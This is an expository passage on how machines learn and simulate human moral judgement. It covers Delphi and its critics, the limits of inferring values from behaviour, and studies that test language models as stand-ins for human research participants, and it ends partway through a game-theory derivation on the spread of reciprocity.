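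Jiang and colleagues replied in a later version of their 2021 paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They did not want anyone to use Delphi for real decisions, though they accepted that people might treat it as an authority.

The comparison with surveys works for the research but less well for the website. A survey reports what percentage of people in a given country disapprove of something, while Delphi's visitors saw only "it's wrong". An answer like "most of the American workers we asked would say it's wrong" would have been much closer to a survey result. But Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that predicting a verdict always amounts to endorsing it, since a historian can predict what a medieval bishop would have condemned without condemning it too.

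Jiang and colleagues pointed out that if objective moral truths exist, which they left open, combining many people's judgements might bring researchers closer to them, just as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging more people's judgements cannot remove a prejudice that most people share.

Talat and colleagues also argued that conflicting judgements cannot add up to a coherent moral system. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophy usually starts from conflicting judgements. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements about cases. He later added that general principles should also correct those judgements, a process of mutual adjustment known as reflective equilibrium. The reply defends moral philosophy well, but Delphi by itself only learns patterns from judgements and does not use general principles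 to correct them.

An article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics non-profit, made a related complaint. The original Delphi paper had dismissed the use of ethical theories as "arbitrary and simplistic", and the article accused the paper of ignoring two decades of work on why neither top-down nor bottom-up methods are enough alone. Later versions of the paper argue for combining the two.

### One set of choices, opposite goals

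Delphi predicts what people say about right and wrong. Some researchers hope to go further and work out what people value from how they behave, so that a machine could pursue the same goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer cannot work out a person's values from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what that person would do in every possible situation.

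The difficulty is that people make mistakes. An observer has to work out both what someone wants and how well they pursue it, and many combinations produce the same behaviour. In an invented example, Ana returns a lost wallet, visits a sick neighbour and forgets her father's birthday. Here are four explanations:

| Ana's goal | How she chooses | Wallet and visit | Birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help others | Picks what serves her goal best, but is forgetful | Successes | A lapse |
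| To hurt others | Picks what serves her goal worst, but is forgetful | Failures | A lucky accident |
| To do exactly what she does | Picks what serves her goal best | Successes | A success |
| None | Would act this way whatever her goal | Neither | Neither |

Armstrong and Mindermann represent the goal as a reward function, R, which gives each available act a number between −1 and 1. Returning the wallet might be worth 1 and keeping it −1. A planner, p, turns the goal into a policy, π, which is a full list of what the person does in each situation:

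p(R) = π

The second row of the table reverses both parts. Returning the wallet is now worth −1 and keeping it 1, but the reversed planner, −p, treats every reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Ana therefore behaves identically in both rows. Following her for another year would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same behaviour in everything she will ever do.

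When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation. By this measure, the second row is about as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. The third and fourth rows are simpler still. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Ana's policy, and these two contain hardly anything else. The first row also has to specify which of her acts were mistakes and how serious they were.

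This last step is less certain than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that every sensible explanation is longer without a formal definition of "sensible", so they argued for it from the complexity of human error. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to separate many such biases from what they really want. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could always design a language in which their favourite explanation was the shortest.

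Which row is right matters a great deal for a machine that acts on Ana's behalf, but not if the aim is only to predict her behaviour. A machine that followed the second row would keep the wallet, and one that followed the third would make sure she forgot her father's birthday again next year.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more ordinary example than the second row. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She stays in. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds the winning cards. Her decision to stay in is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

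In real life, Alice's friends could probably work out which it was by watching her on other occasions, because they already assume a lot about what people want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone has acted irrationally. Alice's friends would still need such assumptions if they asked her what she wanted, because her answer is also behaviour they have to interpret.

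Researchers who study moral judgements have to make similar assumptions. When Jiang and colleagues counted every rejected right as an error, they treated prejudice against poor people as a departure from people's morality rather than part of it. This assumption is reasonable, but they could not have inferred it from the judgements alone.

### Disagreement behind a majority label

To train or test a model, researchers often reduce several people's verdicts to one label by majority vote. If 51 out of 100 people condemn one act and 99 condemn another, both acts get the label "wrong". A model cannot learn from these labels that people were almost evenly split on the first act and nearly unanimous on the second.

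Sometimes the disagreement disappears even earlier, because one of the datasets in the Norm Bank was designed to leave out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. When a writer for Nautilus entered "capital punishment", Delphi returned "It's discretionary". This describes neither side of the debate, since supporters think the state may execute murderers, opponents think it may not, and hardly anyone thinks it is a matter of personal choice. In some of their automatic tests, Jiang and colleagues merged "discretionary" with "positive", so this answer would have counted as approval.

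Majority votes can even produce a contradiction that none of the voters accept. Three people rank lying, stealing and breaking a promise from worst to least bad:

| | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Lying | Stealing | Breaking a promise |
| Person 2 | Stealing | Breaking a promise | Lying |
| Person 3 | Breaking a promise | Lying | Stealing |

Three people can each rank lying, stealing and breaking a promise consistently, yet their majority labels can form a cycle. This happens if two of the three think lying is worse than stealing, two think stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and two think breaking a promise is worse than lying. This result, known as Condorcet's paradox, gives some support to Talat and colleagues' worry about building one moral system out of many people's judgements.

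Researchers can avoid much of this loss by keeping the individual votes. A model can then predict that 51 per cent of people will condemn an act, which is more accurate than labelling the act "wrong". But the same percentage could arise whether people are firmly divided or mostly unsure.

### Right answers by a shortcut

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In everyday descriptions, acts that create jobs are usually good ones, such as opening a shop. If, hypothetically, 99 per cent of the training examples that mention creating jobs have a positive label, a model can learn to approve of anything described as creating jobs. It will be right about 99 per cent of such examples when they come from the same source, but it will also approve of a genocide that creates jobs.

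Delphi seems to have learned something of this kind. Jiang and colleagues found that it sometimes rated a wrong act as acceptable if the description included details that usually accompany good acts. Irrelevant words could also change its verdict. It classed killing a bear and killing a cute bear as wrong, but its answer for killing an ugly bear was mistaken. It labelled torturing a cat "in secret" as "cruel" but torturing one "if others don't see it" as "okay".

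A high score on held-out examples is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned shortcuts, because those examples usually contain the same coincidences as the training data. To test for shortcuts, researchers have to write cases that break these coincidences, such as terrible acts with pleasant side effects. They can also reword a case without changing its meaning, a useful check that is also applied to newer language models.

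### The morals of one period

Delphi's training data mostly record the moral views of Americans in the early twenty-first century. In many countries, smoking indoors around others was once normal, and a model trained on judgements from that time would have approved of it. Talat and colleagues give the more serious example of slavery, which many Americans defended in the nineteenth century. A version of Delphi trained on the judgements of slaveholders could have scored 92.8 per cent while approving of slavery.

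Collecting more judgements from the same period would not have corrected this. Retraining the model every few years would keep it up to date, but it would still follow changes in opinion without contributing to them. Talat and colleagues argue that societies revise their morals through disagreement and debate, so a model that repeats the current majority view leaves out the process that produces better views. Majority labels make the problem worse because early reformers are usually in the minority. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would have been outvoted, and the final dataset would omit their objection.

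### A proof that learning is intractable

These limits leave open whether a machine can learn to imitate human judgement at all. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. In computer science, a problem is intractable if every method for solving it takes impossibly long as the problem gets bigger.

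Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. She doesn't need to succeed on every attempt.

The proof relies on a second problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Its examples are strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does meaningfully better than chance, and the problem is to find out which. A fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve this problem quickly, because it could be run on the strings to see whether the resulting program did better than chance. So if the second problem has no fast solution, there is no fast method for Ingenia's task either.

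*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The strings in the second problem can follow almost any pattern, while Ingenia's examples follow the patterns of human behaviour, so a method might work well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary strings. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn every possible pattern quickly, which computer scientists already knew.

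For example, suppose people judged an act by encrypting its description and condemning it if the result ended in an odd digit. A short program could produce all their verdicts, but nobody could work out the rule from examples. Nothing suggests that people judge this way.

Guerzhoy also showed that the same proof would rule out things machines already do. If the proof were applied to the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, instead of to human behaviour, it would imply that no machine could learn to classify them. Neural networks have classified them since 2012, partly because their design suits natural images. A learning system might likewise have a design that suits human behaviour.

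This objection is convincing, and the theorem gives no reason to think that moral judgement is unlearnable. But Guerzhoy did not prove that human behaviour is learnable. Delphi's results are encouraging for short descriptions of everyday acts, although they cannot show how quickly the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated.

### What more data and more assumptions can do

More data of the same kind would probably not have improved Delphi much. With 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or about 1,400, it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy. Using all of them raised this to 93.2 per cent in the same series of tests.

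Well-chosen data can help more. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from Delphi's website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and asked workers to correct the answers. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on both these corrections and the Norm Bank. Delphi+ got 0.7 per cent of the human rights statements wrong, compared with Delphi's 1.3 per cent, and was just as accurate on the Norm Bank. Similar efforts could expose many shortcuts, fill gaps in Delphi's knowledge of other cultures and preserve disagreements that majority labels hide. But the researchers still had to decide which mistakes were worth correcting.

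Other problems need explicit assumptions. Jiang and colleagues built a second system, Delphi-Hybrid, that combines Delphi with ten moral rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's work, such as "do not kill". Given "mass genocide for the greater good", the system separates the genocide from its supposed benefit. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole description and on each part, along with the verdicts that follow from the rules. A program then discards verdicts that contradict the others and takes a majority vote of the rest, which in this case is negative. Accuracy improved by 3.7 per cent on difficult queries from the website and fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank.

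Researchers can also narrow down what people value by assuming that people usually pursue their goals fairly well. This lets them rule out the possibility that Ana wants to hurt others and always fails. They still have to decide which of her acts were lapses, and they may reasonably disagree.

Researchers cannot choose between sets of moral rules from data alone, however much they collect. Jiang and colleagues used Gert's rules to show that their method works, and they note that other sets of rules could replace them. A set that forbids killing people and one that also forbids killing animals could give opposite verdicts on shooting a bear to save a child. The 1.7 million examples in the Norm Bank can show only which verdict the crowdworkers would prefer.

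## Using language models in place of human participants

Delphi could predict people's verdicts only after training on more than a million examples. General-purpose language models such as GPT can answer moral questions without this training, and they don't tire during long surveys, so some psychologists have tried questioning them instead of people. A language model used this way is called a simulated participant. It is meant to answer as a human participant usually would, even when that answer is a bad one.

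### How researchers question a simulated participant

Researchers usually give the model the same instructions that people receive, for example, to rate how moral an act is on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Many add a few example acts with people's average ratings to show the model how people use the scale. Researchers then ask about each new act several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. They average the model's answers for each act and compare the result with the average human rating.

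The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, r, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. A high correlation can hide large errors. If a model rated every act half as extreme as people did, r would still be 1. Suppose people give eight acts average ratings of −4 (murder), −3, −2, −1 (jumping a queue), 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model that gives −1 to all the bad acts and 1 to all the good ones rates murder and jumping a queue as equally bad, but r is still 0.91.

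### The dispute over reworded scenarios

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between people's moral ratings and those of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). They gave the model 16 example acts and tested it on 464 others, which came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They also checked that the model had not memorised the scenarios.

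GPT-3.5's mistakes included judging killing enemies in war more harshly than people did and failing to condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team. Dillion and colleagues suggested that models do best when a verdict depends on obvious features, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim, and worse when intuitions compete. They called their result "just one anecdote" and recommended using models to supplement human participants.

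In 2025 a group of critics tested whether models were responding to the meaning of such scenarios or only to familiar wording. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios, so that it looked much the same but meant something different. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. They collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models, and warned both that some of the behaviours might seem strange.

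| | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people on reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.61 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. When the scenario was changed so that the prisoners were rightfully convicted, people's average rating of the campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. The critics concluded that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

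In June 2026, Dillion and mostly new co-authors replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They objected that some of the reworded scenarios hardly made sense. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. In another, somebody closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in.

The researchers took 72 of the 2023 scenarios and wrote a new version of each, changing how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated the scenarios. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo (a 2023 version), GPT-4o-mini (2024), GPT-5 (2025) and Qwen-3-32B. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's ratings were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new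 ones. The models' average error was not significantly larger on the new scenarios.

People also rated how confusing each scenario was. The critics' reworded scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.58 for the new scenarios Dillion and colleagues had written. People disagreed more about how to judge the critics' scenarios.

### How much confusing wording explains

The reply then had to establish how much of the critics' result came from unclear sentences. For each of the critics' 30 pairs, Dillion and colleagues calculated how much larger the models' error was on the reworded scenario than on the original. The average gap was 1.08 points on the nine-point scale. They then fitted an equation of this form:

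gap in error = a + b × (difference in confusion) + c × (difference in disagreement)

The number a is the gap that would remain if people found both versions equally confusing and disagreed about them equally. When the equation included only confusion, a was 0.63, still significantly above zero. Adding disagreement lowered it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

This supports the models less than it seems to. People may disagree about a scenario because it makes no sense, in which case their average rating is a poor target for any model, or because the moral question is hard. The equation removes the effect of both kinds of disagreement, so it would also hide a real weakness in the models on hard moral questions. Dillion and her co-authors acknowledge this limit. Thirty pairs are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining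 gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the original.

The new scenarios may also have been an easier test, because they varied harm, help, vulnerability and intention, much the same obvious features that the 2023 paper predicted models would detect. The critics' prisoner example depends on a single word, "rightfully". The example makes perfect sense, but people's ratings of it were unusually spread out, and some people may have misread the word as "wrongfully".

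So the critics' figures exaggerate the problem, because some of their sentences were absurd. But the reply does not show that models reliably detect a small change that reverses a sentence's meaning. Models can also react to changes that should make no difference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. The 2026 reply did not test changes of this kind.

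### Accurate averages and inaccurate individuals

Both sides of this dispute compared models with average human ratings, which are the easiest ratings for a model to match. When people are divided, a model can match the average exactly and still differ from every individual's rating. The 2023 paper had already warned that a language model can act as only a single participant.

Asking the model the same question hundreds of times does not solve this, because random variation in the model's wording is not disagreement between people. In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues put each question to the models 500 times, and the spread of answers was usually among the worst matches to the spread of human answers. They generally did better by asking the models to estimate how widely people's ratings would vary, or what share of people would choose each rating. GPT-5 was good at estimating the shares,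 but Qwen-3-32B gave usable estimates for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

This approach uses the model to forecast public opinion. Some researchers instead try to simulate individuals with persona prompts, which describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person would. Dillion and her co-authors tested this with Llama 3.3 70B and 16,000 real participants from an international survey about family and gender roles. The prompts gave each participant's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Across more than half a million answers, the correlation between the model's answers and the participants' was only 0.28, so the model accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation.

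Part of this shortfall is unavoidable. Two employed Catholic women of 40 from the same Polish town can disagree about whether mothers should work full time, and nothing in the prompt would distinguish them. A fairer benchmark would be a simple statistical model given the same seven facts. But a researcher who treated the simulated answers as those of the 16,000 people would get most individuals badly wrong.

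The models were also less accurate about national averages on this survey than about the American moral scenarios. Across 32 countries, the correlation with average answers was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Stereotypes of whole countries

A model's errors follow a pattern, so averaging over many questions won't reduce them as it would random errors. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models were less accurate about non-Western societies, especially those in the Middle East, than about Western ones.

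Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes how they did this. The survey measured how much people care about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the same questions, ten times per question, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. They then combined the errors on the six values into one distance for each country:

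distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

Each d is the difference between the model's estimate and the human average for one value. If a model were half a point too low on all six values, the distance would be √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.2.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated moral concerns in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the research, reports that the GPT models particularly overestimated care and underestimated purity.

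The language of the questions does not seem to explain the models' underestimates for non-Western populations. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, questioned the models in the same languages, and found the same underestimates. One of the researchers, Mohammad Atari, suspects that the errors come from the training text and from the later training that makes chatbots polite and safe. Because the human survey was online, its participants may be more educated and better connected than their compatriots. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the survey rather than the models.

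Other research seems more encouraging. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models against World Values Survey answers on 19 topics in 55 countries, and the best reached a correlation of about 0.90. The two findings may well be compatible. If people in nearly every country rank the topics in a similar order, from most to least objectionable, a model can achieve a high correlation by learning that order, even if it is wrong about how countries differ.

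Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) looked at those differences more directly by questioning one multilingual model in several languages. Its answers varied with the language, but not in a way that reproduced the moral differences between countries. Its answers matched survey data best for countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. Her results support this most clearly for studies that compare cultures, where using simulated participants could hide a real difference between two countries or suggest one that does not exist.

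### Who should receive a kidney

Models can also misrepresent disagreement within one population. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared people's choices between pairs of kidney patients with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

When one patient had every advantage, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits, the models also tended to choose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as people did. But when these considerations conflicted, the models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever that patient's health or drinking habits, whereas people sometimes preferred an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily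 and had had cancer. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients with fewer dependents, although most people preferred those with more.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In a set of 14 choices, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 per cent of the time, while the models did so 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly often and the models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models. In *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hosseini as suggesting that people may flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. Training a model to give helpful answers may not produce a similar reluctance.

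Training on human choices made language models better at predicting them, but no better than a simpler method. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and had them predict the last ten. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can read and check, reached 78 per cent after training on the same decisions.

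After training on data that included coin flips, the models flipped the coin too, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were for decisions where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75 per cent of the decisions where the person had flipped. A model can therefore match how often people hesitate without identifying which decisions make them hesitate.

### Whether a model has a ranking to report

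Researchers might ask a model to compare wrongs in pairs to learn which ones people consider worst. This assumes that the model's answers follow some ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026). They questioned GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, with extended reasoning switched off.

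The vignettes described seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's freedom, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, and violations of purity or sanctity. The researchers prepared six versions of the 21 possible pairs, from the most to the least severe examples, and presented each version in two orders. With five models, this produced 60 sets of choices. For each choice, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the two answers, instead of asking repeatedly.

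A set of choices fits a ranking only if it is transitive. If lying is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than breaking a promise, then lying must be worse than breaking a promise. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, and only eight did when every choice needed a probability of at least 90 per cent. The researchers also tested whether a model's choices could reflect several rankings, as the choices of a population with different views would, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

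Swapping the order of the two vignettes also changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons, either by producing a different ranking or by changing whether there was one. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model. Its results stayed the same in three of six comparisons.

Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. People's averaged answers also have these two at the top and bottom. None of the models' separate sets had produced the averaged ranking. An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen:

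| Probability of judging | Lying worse than stealing | Stealing worse than breaking a promise | Lying worse than breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the original order, the more likely answers form a circle in which lying is worse than stealing, stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise is worse than lying. In the reversed order, the circle runs the other way. But the averages give a consistent ranking, with lying as worst, then stealing, then breaking a promise. This is the reverse of Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent.

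People are also sensitive to the order of questions. Wasson and colleagues did not test whether the models would be more consistent if they could reason before answering. In every set, the examples of physical harm were more severe than those of disloyalty, which might explain why physical harm ranked first. The main warning holds despite these limitations, because a model can reproduce the average human ranking even if its individual answers follow no ranking. Its agreement with the average is therefore no reason to treat it as a person with stable priorities.

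### Centaur as a simulated participant

Perhaps general-purpose chatbots are the wrong models to use in place of people. Centaur, the model that helped to improve readable equations, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's answers from 160 psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* argues that understanding the mind requires moving from theories of single abilities to an integrated one. It also proposes using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people.

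Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting a participant is easier than replacing one. Centaur is given a person's first nine choices when it predicts the tenth, but a replacement would have to make all ten itself. Suppose someone picks the left-hand option 50 times and then the right-hand option 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be wrong only on the first choice and at the switch. If the same program had to make the choices itself, it would pick the same option every time.

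The researchers tested this with a similar task, in which one option gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap halfway through. They generated the target choices with a standard equation for human learning. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama, the model it was built from. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted.

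In a second task, people explore an unfamiliar option more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices well too, but did not show this effect when it played alone. On a card-sorting test outside its training, it did worse than a specialised model at both predicting choices and playing alone.

None of these tasks was about morality. The reworded moral scenarios are a closer test. Centaur's ratings of them changed only slightly more than the Llama model's and much less than people's. Training on 160 experiments evidently did little to make Centaur respond to changes in meaning as people do.

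Other critics doubt that Centaur explains anything, even when its predictions are right. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of thought and is therefore on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that does not could appear equivalent if researchers compare only their outputs.

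These are strong objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but a simulated participant does not have to be one. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, which is very useful to biologists even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A black-box model could be equally useful to psychologists if it behaved like people, but in these tests Centaur often did not.

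### Checking the simulation against people

*AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) raised the most general objection within weeks of the 2023 result. The objection applies even to a model that researchers already know to be fairly accurate about average opinion. If the model gives a surprising verdict on a new vignette, for which they have no human answers, that verdict may reveal something about people, or it may result from some odd detail of the prompt. The researchers can find out only by asking people, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

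Researchers can often get a defensible answer by checking only a sample of the model's responses against people's. Checking every response would make the simulation pointless. Suppose they want people's average rating of 1,000 vignettes and show people 100 of them, chosen at random. The model's average for all 1,000 is −1.2, and on the 100 checked vignettes its ratings are on average 0.3 points harsher than people's. The researchers can then estimate the human average for the whole set as −0.9, and use the variation in the model's errors on the 100 to estimate roughly how far off that might be.

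This works only because the 100 vignettes are a random sample of the 1,000. It would not justify using the model for a new type of dilemma, another country or a different wording. It also gives only an average, so it offers little assurance about any single vignette, especially a surprising one. Harding and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for the discoveries that would make simulated participants most valuable.

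Researchers also cannot rely on the model's confidence to identify when it is likely to be wrong. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings was almost unrelated to the size of its errors (r = −0.02). GPT-4o-mini tended to make larger errors when it was more confident.

Better models will not fully replace human participants, because a model's training data, like Delphi's, record the opinions of one period. Harding and colleagues give the example of American attitudes towards LGBT issues, which shifted rapidly in the 2000s.

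In the 2026 study, GPT-5 predicted which vignettes people would misunderstand much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.31 between predicted and actual human confusion. This counts against an earlier expectation that language models would be poor at this task because they process text so well themselves. Researchers can therefore use a recent model to find unclear sentences before a study begins, although human ratings were needed to establish that this works.

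### A procedure for using simulated participants

How much checking a simulation needs depends on what researchers want to do with the answers.

| Use | Is it defensible? | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses and drafting vignettes | Yes | Whether a person finds them sensible |
| Finding confusing wording | Yes, with a recent model | Its predictions against a small set of human confusion ratings |
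| Estimating average ratings for many similar vignettes | Yes, after correcting for errors | A random sample of the same vignettes, rated by the population of interest |
| Estimating how much people disagree | Provisionally | The predicted share of people giving each rating against the actual shares |
| Comparing countries or minority groups | Not without human data from each group | Errors for each group separately |
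| Standing in for particular individuals | No | – |
| Establishing a new moral principle | No, but a surprising answer can suggest one | People's answers to the same vignettes |

For the uses that involve estimating people's answers, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what to estimate, for which population, and how large an error would be acceptable. In the 2026 study, when Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human participants into two random halves, the average ratings of the halves differed by about 0.23 points. A model cannot reasonably be expected to do much better than that.
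2. Record the exact model, version, date, settings and prompt. The 0.95 from 2023 belongs to text-davinci-003 and says little about any other model.
3. Change things that should not matter, such as the labels and the order of the options, and see whether the answers stay the same. Then change a word that reverses the meaning, and see whether they move as people's do.
4. Collect human answers to a random sample of the vignettes. Compare the size and direction of the errors and the spread of answers as well as the correlation, and see whether a simple equation or decision tree would do just as well.
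5. Use the simulated answers only for vignettes and populations like those in the sample, and repeat the checks whenever the model changes or public opinion may have moved.

Researchers can plan these checks using a template by the psychologists Angelike and Heck, described in the University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation zur Evaluierung von Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how much ratings vary between models and prompts and how well they match human ratings. Angelike and Heck tried it on the emotional tone of short phrases, so a moral psychologist would have to supply the vignettes and human raters.

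## Simulating how moral behaviour arises and spreads

Norms such as sharing equally or returning favours develop between people who deal with each other many times, whereas a simulated participant answers questions about moral cases one at a time. Researchers therefore use agent-based simulations to study how such norms spread.

### The parts of an evolutionary simulation

Much of this work uses evolutionary game theory, which began as an application of the mathematics of games to biology. A simulation of this kind has four parts. The agents are the members of the population. Each agent has a strategy, which is a rule for how to treat the agents it meets. Payoffs specify how much each agent gains or loses from a meeting, given what both of them do. Finally, an updating rule makes successful strategies more common. Jason Alexander and Brian Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, describe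 the most widely studied rule, the replicator dynamics:

new share = old share × (average payoff of the strategy ÷ average payoff of the population)

If 20 per cent of the agents follow a strategy that earns 10 per cent more than the average, 22 per cent will follow it in the next generation. In biology, this happens because successful animals have more offspring. Skyrms (1999) argues in *Reply to critics* that the rule also suits cultural change, because people imitate those who are doing well. This works even if the agents have no idea of right and wrong.

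### How common reciprocity must be before it spreads

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide whether to help the other. In this example, helping lowers the helper's score by 1 and raises the other agent's score by 3. The table shows the first agent's score.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2 | −1 |
| Agent refuses | 3 | 0 |

Refusing always earns 1 more than helping, whatever the partner does. Yet two agents who help each other do better than two who refuse.

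Now suppose that after each round there is a chance w that the same two agents will play again. The average number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w). That is two rounds if w is 0.5 and ten if w is 0.9.

The population contains two kinds of agent. Defectors never help. Reciprocators help in the first round and then copy whatever their partner did in the previous one, a strategy called tit-for-tat that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous with his computer tournaments. Over a whole encounter, they earn the following:

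- Two reciprocators help each other in every round, so each earns 2/(1 − w).
- A reciprocator who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards.
- A defector who meets a reciprocator gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards.
- Two defectors earn nothing.

If x is the share of reciprocators and agents meet at random, the averages are:

reciprocators: x × 2/(1 − w) − (1 − x)

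defectors: 3x

Reciprocators spread if their average is higher. Rearranging the inequality gives:

x > (1 − w) / (2w)

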